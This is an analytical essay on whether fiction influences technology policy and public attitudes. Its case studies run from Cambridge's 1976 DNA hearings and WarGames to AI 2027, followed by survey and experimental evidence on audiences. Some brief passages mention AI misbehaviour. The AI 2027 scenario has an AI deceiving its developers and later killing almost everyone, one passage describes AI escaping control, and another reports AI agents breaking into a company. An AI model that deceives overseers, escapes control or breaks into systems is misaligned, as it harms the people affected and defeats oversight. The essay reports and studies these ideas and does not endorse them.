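In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* quotes his press release, in which he warned of a creation that "turns around to destroy the creator". According to Cambridge Day, he said at a hearing that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Gizmodo also quotes him asking whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". He obviously knew the story, though perhaps from the films, since in the novel Frankenstein is the scientist and not the creature.

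On 7 July the council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, and later extended it by another three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by critics of the research, gives the vote as 5–4. The events before the vote suggest reasons other than fear of monsters, although with a margin of one, a single councillor frightened by talk of them could have decided it.

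*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reconstructs how the matter reached Mayor Vellucci. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and scientists who shared their worry invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review it. The Boston Phoenix then ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which one of Vellucci's secretaries noticed. Vellucci probably had enough reason to distrust the laboratory without Frankenstein. He had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to solve the parking problem. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease contracted at work. He asked the scientists whether such research would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

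The outcome doesn't look much like the story either. The council appointed a board of residents, who heard 75 hours of testimony. The board said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its task, and recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. In February 1977 the council adopted nearly all of the board's proposals. The council banned only experiments that needed the highest of four levels of containment, one level above Harvard's planned laboratory. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted for the ordinance after his amendment for a complete ban failed.

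*Frankenstein* may have had more effect on what people worried about. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. An escaping monster resembles an accidental release more than a weapon built on purpose. But people also worry about laboratory accidents for reasons unrelated to novels, so even this effect is uncertain.

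### Reagan and *WarGames*

Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames* (1983) is the best case for a film's influence. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games dials into an American military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it at Camp David, as KCRW recounts from *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war. Kaplan, quoted in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), says that Reagan told his advisers the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking military officer, whether such a break-in was possible. Kaplan says Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. About fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on protecting the government's computers and telecommunications.

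Reagan therefore acted on the story, at least by asking the question. It is less clear whether the directive would have come anyway. The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins with the rapid growth of computing and the security problems that came with it. An undated text with the same title in the CIA's files describes the purpose as a defence against "the hostile intelligence threat", which means foreign spies rather than teenage hackers. The CIA's catalogue dates what appears to be an early draft to 1 September 1983, about three months after Reagan saw the film. Officials may have started it in response to his question, or may already have been working on it.

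Congress also pressed for action. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's audit office, describes the directive as broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended. The subcommittee had shown a clip from *WarGames* at its hearings in September 1983, so its recommendations may not show that the government would have acted without the film. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers.

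*WarGames* seems to have brought an old expert warning to people who could act on it. The film was accurate where it mattered, because anyone with a telephone line and a password could also enter some real computers. Without the film, a directive would probably still have come, but later and with less of the president's attention.

### The British vote on hybrid embryos

British scientists wanted to replace the nucleus of a cow's egg with the nucleus of a human cell. The resulting embryo's DNA would be almost entirely human. The scientists hoped to obtain stem cells for studying disease without using human eggs, which are scarce. In December 2006 the government proposed to ban such embryos, citing public unease. Scientists and patients' groups protested, and by May 2007 ministers had changed their minds.

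At Easter 2008, before the House of Commons voted, Cardinal Keith O'Brien, the leader of Scotland's Catholics, condemned the plans as experiments of "Frankenstein proportion". Newspapers covered his attack so widely that few members of Parliament can have missed it. On 19 May, the Commons rejected an amendment to ban the hybrids by 336 votes to 176. The members who voted for the ban may have shared the cardinal's religious objections, which don't depend on *Frankenstein*.

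The law did forbid anyone to implant a hybrid embryo in a woman or keep it for more than 14 days, so no creature could be born and turn on its maker. Britain had applied the 14-day limit to human embryos since 1990, so that limit was not a new precaution against monsters. The research soon dwindled anyway, partly because it failed to attract money and partly because scientists had learned to turn adult cells into something like embryonic stem cells without using eggs.

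If fiction influenced this case, it most likely did so through the public unease of 2006, which ministers treated as a reason for a ban. Some of that unease may have come from *Frankenstein*. To test this, a historian would have to read the responses to the government's consultation and separate objections based on religion, animal welfare or safety from a general feeling that the thing was monstrous.

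### Killer robots

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, took its name from science fiction. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a report subtitled *The Case against Killer Robots*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in April 2013, and that November governments agreed to discuss such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva.

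Seven months is fast for arms control, so the campaign probably had some effect, but it is unclear how much of that effect came from its name. A United Nations investigator, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium in the same year using the drier term "lethal autonomous robotics". The American Department of Defense issued its own policy on autonomous weapons two days after the 2012 report, too soon for the report to have caused it. Some of the same campaigners had already won treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, although no famous film villain is associated with either weapon.

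In November 2017 campaigners showed diplomats in Geneva *Slaughterbots*, a short film made for them in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill people. The film resembles real weapons more closely than *The Terminator* does, because its drones have no wishes of their own and do what they are programmed to do. It didn't produce a treaty. Decisions in Geneva require consensus, so a few military powers can block an agreement. In December 2024, after ten years of talks, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to hold more.

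A survey experiment has tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" turns the public against them, but diplomats who work from written instructions may be harder to sway than survey respondents.

### *AI 2027* as a political text

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. In their month-by-month account, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its research, China steals one of its models, and the company's staff find signs that a later model is deceiving them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

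Unlike Huxley, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted officials to treat their story, "AI 2027", as a prediction. "AI 2027" gives dates and explains its assumptions, so readers can check the forecast against events and see whether it was wrong. When they published it, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a better guess than 2027 for the main developments.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would not pause too. In the story, too, fear of China is the main argument against slowing down. The scenario may have made the dangers more vivid to Vance, but it didn't visibly change the policy. He had already argued against excessive regulation of AI in a speech in Paris in February, two months before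 *AI 2027* came out, and in July the administration published a plan called *Winning the Race*.

Readers can use *AI 2027* to support opposite policies. Someone who fears the AI will take it as a reason to slow down, while someone who fears China may remember the theft and conclude that America needs better security and more speed. Because officials who read it may favor different policies, its influence is hard to detect from policy alone.

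### How a vision becomes policy

A story can also affect politics without anyone acting on it directly, if it becomes part of what Jasanoff calls a sociotechnical imaginary. This is a picture of the future that a group shares, that institutions build into their laws, budgets and offices, and that people keep repeating in speeches and documents. An official can then act on that picture without having come across the story it came from.

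Oldenburg and Papyshev examine three texts on AI and ask what future each one describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change.

| Group and text | What happens if nobody intervenes | Who should act | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | AI escapes control and probably kills everyone | Governments together | A global "off switch" |
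| Accelerationist (Marc Andreessen) | Markets and technology bring abundance | Entrepreneurs | Less regulation |
| Critical (Distributed AI Research Institute) | AI deepens existing inequality | Affected communities | The right to refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev mainly criticise all three for treating the future as fixed unless people adopt each group's remedy. They call this determinism, which is a bit unfair. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it is making a conditional prediction, and it may be correct. Their criticism is stronger where a group recognises only one remedy. A person who believes the choice is between a worldwide halt and extinction will have little interest in better rules for reporting accidents, for example.

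They find the same thinking in policies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the assumption that more computing power means more danger. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, although a "low-risk" system may do harm if someone uses it in an unexpected way. In January 2025 President Trump replaced Biden's approach with an order that treats AI as a race for American leadership.

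That reversal suggests that these visions don't restrict governments for very long. Biden's order lasted about fifteen months before an election brought in people with a different vision. The reporting threshold probably didn't come from a story, since regulators had a practical reason to choose it. They can count calculations before anyone knows what a model will do. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, did credit a film with some influence. He told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible*, which features a rogue AI, at Camp David and found plenty more to worry about. But the parallel with Reagan is weakened by Reed's account that Biden was already worried, and by the fact that his staff had been negotiating safety commitments with AI companies before the film came out.

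Oldenburg and Papyshev found a resemblance between manifestos and policies, but they admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They suggest that researchers interview the people involved.

Journalists help to keep these visions in public view. On 20 September 2026, two months after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the company Hugging Face, National Public Radio published *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), a film discussion headlined "The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming". The headline credits film-makers with a prediction, but they have made films about killer machines for so long that almost any serious accident with AI would have resembled one of them, and nobody writes headlines about the plots that didn't come true. In TIME, *AI’s Frankenstein Moment* (Luzzi, 2026) made a different claim, that Shelley's novel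 can help people to understand AI and deal with it, which could be true even if Shelley predicted nothing.

In both cases, writers used a familiar story in a year of real incidents, which makes fiction's influence harder to measure from now on. An official who mentions *The Terminator* when calling for stricter rules may be reacting to the film, to the incidents, or to a headline that linked the two.

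### Overregulation and overdue precautions

An essay in New Humanist, a British magazine, argues that fear of superintelligence could do more harm than the machines themselves, because frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and keep them after the fear fades. The essay credits the investor Peter Thiel with an early version of this warning and notes that he has invested in AI companies. His financial interest is a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

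The essay judges a law by whether it is open to public debate and challenge, limited in scope, and reversible. The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States do poorly on this test because no legislature created them, although they can only make recommendations. The EU's AI Act does better because elected representatives voted for it and people can complain under it, but it has no expiry date that would force lawmakers to rethink it properly. None of this amounts to tyranny, so the essay describes a possible future danger that fear of AI has not yet brought about.

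In *An Age of Frankenstein*, Conley (2018) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that science fiction gives a society practice in thinking about a technology before it arrives. Her main example is in vitro fertilisation in Britain. In 1969, after Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe fertilised a human egg in the laboratory, the Guardian printed a cartoon in which a test-tube baby grows into a monster and stuffs the scientist into the tube. Two years later, the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a study group of scientists, politicians, lawyers and church representatives. Before the first test-tube baby was born in 1978, the group had called for new laws on sperm banks and laboratory fertilisation.

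Conley shows that people discussed the technology early and that many of them used *Frankenstein* and *Brave New World* in doing so. But the study group came two years after a real laboratory success and almost forty years after *Brave New World*, so the success is the more likely cause. The discussion was also slow to produce precautions, as Parliament didn't pass a law until 1990, when the first test-tube baby was twelve. The stories also had a drawback, because in 1974 the biologist Anne McLaren expected the public to regard a test-tube baby as "a cross between the virgin birth and Frankenstein".

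Cambridge is a better example of precautions that did little harm. The Economist's *One city's concern* reported that research was delayed by seven months, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. When the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge despite its strict rules, partly because "the battle" had already "been fought" there, while neighbouring cities were unpredictable. According to Scheffler, the city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive them. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Still, it is hard to call the precautions overdue, because recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis anywhere, even in places with looser rules, so the danger was probably smaller than people feared.

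Reagan's directive is evidence for both sides. The government's computers were vulnerable, and experts had been saying so for sixteen years before *WarGames*. But the directive also gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, a leading role in protecting computer systems well beyond the military, and officials later tried to extend that role to unclassified information. Congress, which had not voted on any of this, objected, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave responsibility for sensitive civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards. In Cambridge, residents could question the scientists before the council voted, and no such powers had to be taken back later.

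## What surveys and interviews show about audiences

Most people leave no public record of how stories have affected them, so researchers have to ask them. The most detailed answers about AI come from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports on interviews with 60 Budapest undergraduates aged 19 to 23. None studied science or engineering or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

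### The imagination gap

The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad future with robots and AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Most surveys don't separate what people imagine from what they expect, although a person can picture a robot war in detail and think it will never happen.

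Students easily imagined bad futures. One described everything in flames and people running from robots, with the survivors living in smaller civilisations, and added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. The good futures were mostly short and vague, such as better health care and more security. Students who gave details tended to describe household conveniences, such as robots that cook and wash the dishes. Only a few mentioned a film in support of a good future, and they named *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which depicts a utopia. In *Elysium*, the rich live in comfort on a space station above a ruined Earth. Some students based their good future on the pleasant part of a film, before things go wrong.

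Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". By their definition, people are better able to imagine and describe bad technological futures than good ones because dystopian stories circulate widely. The interviews are better evidence for the gap than for its cause. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, but a disaster may be easier to describe than a good society even for someone who has never seen a film, because only one thing has to go wrong. Researchers could test this by asking the same students to describe the best and worst futures of something with few famous films about it, such as dentistry. If the worst future still came more easily, films would probably not be the main reason for the gap.

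When the interviewers asked what would really happen, the students were much calmer. Six thought science fiction entirely unrealistic, two thought it highly realistic, and nearly everyone else thought it exaggerated something true. Those who expected the disasters at all tended to put them 100 to 200 years away, and the students thought household robots far more achievable. This is evidence against the simplest account of how films cause fear, in which people judge an outcome likely because it comes easily to mind. Films could still have a smaller effect, since the students might have thought disaster even less likely if they had grown up without *The Terminator*.

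Vicsek and Pinter worry about the political consequences. If people can't describe a future with AI that they would want, they can only react to harms, and if the most vivid harm is a distant uprising, they may pay less attention to biased algorithms and lost jobs. They suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't measure anyone's political behaviour. They also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. A few students had already begun to react this way, becoming more favourable to AI because they found the films so negative.

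### Film titles as shorthand

About a third of the students used a film title in place of a description. When the interviewer asked one of them to describe a negative distant future, she said "Like the Matrix!" Her answer doesn't make clear what she was afraid of. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world and use their bodies for energy, so she could have meant slavery, deception or humans losing to machines.

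In a 2008 paper, the British researchers Hughes and Kitzinger described the same habit in focus groups about emerging technologies. According to Vicsek and Pinter, who take the term "shorthand" from them, the British participants used fiction more as a metaphor or illustration than as a source of beliefs about what would happen. In 2010 Kitzinger criticised what she called the "sci-fi alibi", the use of science fiction fears to explain away public concerns about risk. Someone who mentions "Terminator" in a discussion of autonomous weapons may have good reasons to worry about them and use the film only because everyone knows it.

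Vicsek and Pinter accept most of this but think fiction does more than illustrate, because students who dismissed the films still struggled to come up with an equally detailed alternative. It is hard to tell from students' own accounts whether they are right. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, including 43 of the 52 who said it had influenced them at least somewhat (83 per cent) and seven of the eight who said it had not (88 per cent). Eight people are too few for the difference to mean anything, but there is no sign that students who felt influenced by fiction were more likely to bring it up.

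Many of the students knew these stories secondhand, from internet jokes or from friends. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

The students relied less on fiction in the second round of interviews than in the first. In the first round, many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. These students talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, and had largely dropped the earlier assumption that a machine could never be creative. Some thought using AI showed how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what might come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently.

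Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each round, so the comparison can't show how any one person's views changed, although several said theirs had. News coverage of AI also changed greatly between the rounds and could have had the same effect as using the tools.

### Do science fiction viewers fear AI more?

Sixty students in one city can't show how common any of this is. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. They first asked what came to mind when people thought about artificial intelligence. About 11 per cent named something from science fiction, and only 35 people mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. "Robots" was far more common, with 554 mentions.

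The share is much lower than in Budapest mostly because the question was different. The Americans had one box to fill in, while the students talked for at least half an hour and had to describe the worst future they could imagine. Another 13 per cent of the Americans described AI as dangerous or out of control, with answers such as machines taking over, surveillance or job losses, and 9 per cent wrote about progress. Only 1 per cent mentioned both a danger and a fictional AI, but the overlap between people who think of films and people who are afraid may be larger. Many answers were a single word, and someone who wrote only "Terminator" may well have meant it as a warning.

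Brewer and colleagues then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, by asking people about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Support had no significant overall relationship with how often people watched science fiction. Six months later they surveyed 1,205 of the same people again, to see whether viewers had changed their minds more than others who started with similar views. The difference between the least and most frequent viewers was about 0.06 of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For comparison, women's support was 0.22 of a point lower than men's, with their earlier views and other characteristics held constant.

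Brewer and colleagues found a relationship only when they took into account whether people also followed technology news or talked about technology with friends, family and co-workers. Their statistical model predicts these levels of support for the second survey.

| Respondents | Rarely watch science fiction | Watch it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follow technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
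| Rarely talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talk about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Among people who followed technology news, science fiction fans supported AI more than non-viewers did. Brewer and colleagues had predicted this because American news at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger (55 against 33 per cent of the 114 stories they examined), and they thought such news might help viewers discount the menacing machines in science fiction. They had made no prediction about conversation, which showed the opposite pattern. Their explanation is that frightening films are more fun to talk about than reassuring ones, but they didn't record any conversations.

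The differences in the table look large because they compare people at the extremes. Adding all these combinations of habits to the model raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent, so knowing them would hardly help anyone guess a particular person's opinion. The article also gives an odds ratio of 10.02 for the link between watching science fiction and naming a fictional AI, which would make viewing a very strong predictor. This must be a misprint, because the coefficient printed beside it implies an odds ratio of about 1.3.

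In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, frequent viewers of science fiction were more clearly enthusiastic about mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet fit to live on), neither of which exists yet. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 of a point higher among the most frequent viewers than among the least frequent, with age, income, religion and other characteristics held constant. For terraforming the difference was about half a point. Frequent viewers also thought terraforming somewhat more likely to happen.

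Much fiction about mind uploading is horrifying, such as an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps uploaded minds as imprisoned servants. Either viewers find the idea attractive despite such stories, or people who already like the idea watch them. The researchers thought that absorption in the story might explain part of the link, and statistically it did. But they gave everyone who rarely watched science fiction an absorption score of zero, so the score is partly a second measure of how often people watch it.

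Other American surveys have found that science fiction viewers are more supportive of therapeutic cloning and gene editing, though in one survey they had more reservations about robots. Heavier viewers are therefore not reliably more fearful. "Science fiction" in these questions covers both *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, with its friendly android Data, so opposite effects could also cancel out.

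Researchers at the University of Texas asked Americans whether AI in entertainment is realistic. People who thought so were more likely to imagine AI as a romantic partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or spies on people. This could be because films shape beliefs, or because people who already believe in a robot apocalypse find *The Terminator* more realistic than others do.

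Cave and Dihal identified their four hopes and four fears by surveying stories. With Coughlan, they also tested all eight on a representative sample of the British public, describing each in a sentence without naming a film, for example that AI "might become the perfect friend". Only two, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. The other two hopes, a perfect friend and stronger military power, caused more concern than excitement. People can therefore fear an idea that a classification of stories counts as a hope. But the survey didn't establish where people had come across the ideas, and the best-known ones, about automation, are in the news as often as in films.

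### France, India, Japan and the United States

People often say that the Japanese don't share the West's fear of robots, and they usually credit Japanese stories such as *Astro Boy*, in which a robot child fights for peace. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a commissioned YouGov survey of a little over 500 people in each of four countries, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023. The questions covered only AI in weapons, so the survey is a narrow but useful test of the claim.

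Most Japanese respondents who gave a substantive answer in their own words were negative about AI weapons. One wrote that it was scary to think of a runaway AI "like in a movie". Some mentioned *AI Collapse*, a Japanese thriller in which a medical AI runs out of control. Earlier Ipsos polls, which Bode and colleagues cite, found that 48 per cent of Japanese people opposed autonomous weapons in 2018 and about 59 per cent in 2020. In the United States, 55 per cent were opposed. India was the exception, with half or more supporting such weapons in both polls.

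The Japanese don't welcome every kind of robot, but those who object to robot soldiers may be objecting to war rather than to machines. Several respondents said they opposed all wars, and others mentioned Japan's pacifist constitution. Japanese respondents reported relatively little influence from stories of AI rising up against humanity, and a third of them said that none of the four kinds of story in the survey had influenced their thinking, compared with 9 per cent of Indians. Someone who opposes robot soldiers might still welcome robot nurses, so researchers would have to ask about both in several countries to find out whether the Japanese fear robots less in general.

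They would also have to allow for differences in how people answer surveys. Japanese respondents chose "unsure" far more often than anyone else, and Bode and colleagues cite research in which East Asian respondents avoided extreme answers. These habits could make Japanese people look calmer than they are. The same problem affects the question about whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating AI weapons.

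| Country | Respondents | Most notable answer on influence | "I don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 508 | 39% yes | 58% |
| India | 510 | 57% yes | 50% |
| Japan | 508 | 51% unsure | 76% |
| United States | 511 | 51% yes | 42% |

Bode and colleagues conclude that most respondents in France, India and the United States felt influenced, but 39 per cent is not a majority. The last column is a better guide to how useful these answers are. In every country, many people couldn't say how popular culture had influenced them, and many who did answer said only that AI should be regulated. In India, another 15 per cent gave unusable answers, including text copied from websites and text that appeared to be AI-generated. The Indian respondents also answered in English, so they were probably better educated than most Indians and had probably seen more American films.

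Even so, stories cross borders. Respondents in all four countries associated an AI uprising with English-language films such as *The Terminator*. More than a quarter of Indians named works of popular culture, mostly films such as India's own *Robot*, its sequel *2.0*, and *Ra.One*. Machines turn on people in these films too, yet Indians were the most favourable to AI weapons, and some wrote that AI would help their army protect them. Bode and colleagues did no statistical tests, so small differences between countries should be ignored. The contrast between India and the other three is more believable because the Ipsos polls found it too.

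Respondents also worried about things that the usual stories leave out. Many Americans, for example, worried less about AI rebelling than about the wrong people using it or about it malfunctioning. *The Terminator* may therefore have less influence on people's fears than we might expect from its fame.

### Public opinion on altering human genes

Ramos, Almeida and Olsson (2023), in *What do people think about genetic engineering?*, reviewed 53 publications of survey results from 1987 to 2020 on the genetic engineering of people and animals. They found that in almost every country, most people approve of changing a patient's genes to treat or prevent a serious disease, but most oppose changing genes to make somebody more intelligent or better looking. People are more divided on germline editing, and more of them support it when the purpose is to prevent disease.

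Opposition to enhancement is widespread but not universal, and it depends on what the enhancement is for. In surveys from 1995 and 2000, large majorities of Thais and smaller majorities of Indians approved of improving the physical characteristics and intelligence that children would inherit. British people were relatively open to gene editing that would prolong life.

The public also doesn't separate treatment from enhancement quite where a doctor might. In one British survey, only two people in ten approved of gene therapy for alcoholism or aggressive behaviour, even though the question described these as disorders to treat. In a Dutch survey, seven in ten accepted germline editing to avoid an inherited neuromuscular disease, but only three in ten accepted it to make a child resistant to HIV, the purpose He Jiankui gave for his experiment. HIV resistance prevents a disease, but the child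 would not have inherited HIV and can avoid it in other ways, which may be why many people treated the edit more like an enhancement.

Surveys in several countries had found this distinction by 1995, so *Gattaca*, which came out in 1997, can't have created it. *Brave New World* is old enough to have created it, but so are religious objections and memories of eugenics. The reasons people give don't show which of these influenced them. According to Ramos and colleagues, opponents of germline editing often say that it is unnatural or that scientists are playing God by creating designer babies. Both a reader of *Frankenstein* and a churchgoer who has never read it might give these reasons.

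American approval of germline editing against disease appears to have risen quickly, from between three and five people in ten in two 2016 surveys to six in ten in 2017 and seven in ten in 2018. But the surveys asked different questions, and a question about curing a baby's serious illness will get more support than one about changing the genes of unborn babies. The apparent rise is therefore weak evidence that fiction about genetics, which had become milder by then, changed people's opinions. Many of the surveys are also poorly documented. Of the 53 publications, 32 don't report whether their questions gave consistent results, and only half discuss possible bias.

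People who knew more about genetics also tended to be more favourable to gene therapy, though in most surveys the relationship was weak or the researchers didn't show that it was more than chance. This makes any link between science fiction and attitudes to gene therapy harder to interpret, since people interested in genetics may both learn more about it and watch more films about it.

### Why these surveys can't establish cause

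Because people choose what they watch, viewers and non-viewers differ before the film starts. This difference can produce a correlation between watching a film and holding certain opinions, even if the film has no effect.

A survey can find that frequent viewers of science fiction are more supportive of AI even if watching it changes nobody's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are technology enthusiasts. Of the enthusiasts, 60 per cent watch a lot of science fiction and 70 per cent support AI. Of the others, 20 per cent watch a lot and 40 per cent support AI. Suppose also that, within each group, people who watch a lot are as likely to support AI as people who watch little. There will then be 400 frequent viewers, of whom 250 (210 enthusiasts and 40 others) support AI, or 62.5 per cent. Among the 600 people who watch little, 300 will support AI, or 50 per cent, so the survey will show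 a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

Researchers deal with this by comparing similar people. In this example, the gap would disappear if they compared enthusiasts only with other enthusiasts. Brewer and colleagues adjusted in this way for age, education, politics, religion, reliance on technology and other characteristics. But they could adjust only for what they had measured, and their survey had no direct question about, say, a childhood love of gadgets.

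If researchers survey the same people twice and find that science fiction viewing in March predicts a change in opinion by September, the change can't have caused the viewing. A third factor could still have caused both, since enthusiasts might watch more science fiction in March and also warm to AI more quickly over the summer. Dropout is another limitation, as 38 per cent of the first sample didn't take part in the second survey.

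Surveys can miss real effects too. A person who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 and has been wary of intelligent machines ever since would have been just as wary in March 2020 as in September, so a study of changes over those six months would not detect the film's effect. A film can also influence people who never see it, through jokes, headlines and conversation. Viewers and non-viewers would then hold similar opinions because it had influenced both. The Budapest student who said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it would count as a non-viewer.

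## What experiments on audiences show

People who have seen more films about robots tend to like robots better, even when the films are menacing. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and how they felt about robots. The correlation was 0.28, so viewing accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to watch the films. They recruited 132 participants at a London film night where the audience came in costume, and they acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction were probably already interested in technology.

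Random assignment spreads such people evenly between the groups, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from what the researchers showed them. Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A difference of 0.2 is small, and means that a random member of the higher group would outscore one from the lower group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

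A whole film takes up to two hours to show, so most researchers have changed only a word, a picture or a few pages of text.

### Loaded words and menacing pictures

Supporters of autonomous weapons accuse the campaign against "killer robots" of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and summarised the results on the politics website Good Authority. They compared answers to questions with and without the phrase "killer robots". They also gave everyone a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Answering this first would bring the films to mind, so a randomly chosen half of the sample answered it before the questions about weapons, and the other half answered it afterwards.

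Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" didn't change support for a ban campaign either, and concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label.

The heaviest viewers of science fiction were an exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and even more if they had answered the film questions first. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder of films probably strengthened their opposition. We can't tell whether years of watching films made these people responsive to the reminder or whether they differed in some other way, because their viewing habits weren't randomly assigned. Young and Carpenter call the effect strong but give no figure in their summary. The result also needs repeating, because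 it appears only in a small part of a sample of 1,000. It is plausible, though, since the questions can only remind people of films they have seen.

For genetics, *A CRISPR New World* (Weisberg, Badgio and Chatterjee, 2017) tested five terms for altering human DNA. The study recruited 1,249 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read a paragraph that called the technology genetic modification, editing, engineering, surgery or hacking, with the term chosen at random. Participants then rated whether scientists should be researching it, from −3 ("Absolutely Not") to 3 ("Absolutely Yes"). The term made no significant difference in this study or in a second one of 1,244 people, so "editing", the comparison that Feng Zhang used at the Hong Kong summit, did not draw significantly more support than "hacking".

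None of the five terms comes from a story, so "Frankenstein" might still affect support even though "hacking" didn't. The participants had also just read a paragraph on what the technology could do, so they had little need to rely on its name. Weisberg and colleagues add that support, which averaged 1.65 in the first study, may have been too high for a word to raise it much further.

The best evidence that wording matters little comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as if it were a person, for example by saying that language models "think". Critics say that it misleads people about what AI can do. Hou and colleagues gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. They randomly assigned each participant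 a version with or without anthropomorphic language. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including who is responsible when it does harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this can provide evidence that there is no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the other, whether AI would be as good as teachers, was inconclusive. The groups they compared may not have been quite alike, because they excluded people who did badly on a reading test. In the language model groups, this removed 19 per cent of those who read the plain version and 12.5 per cent of those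 who read the anthropomorphic one.

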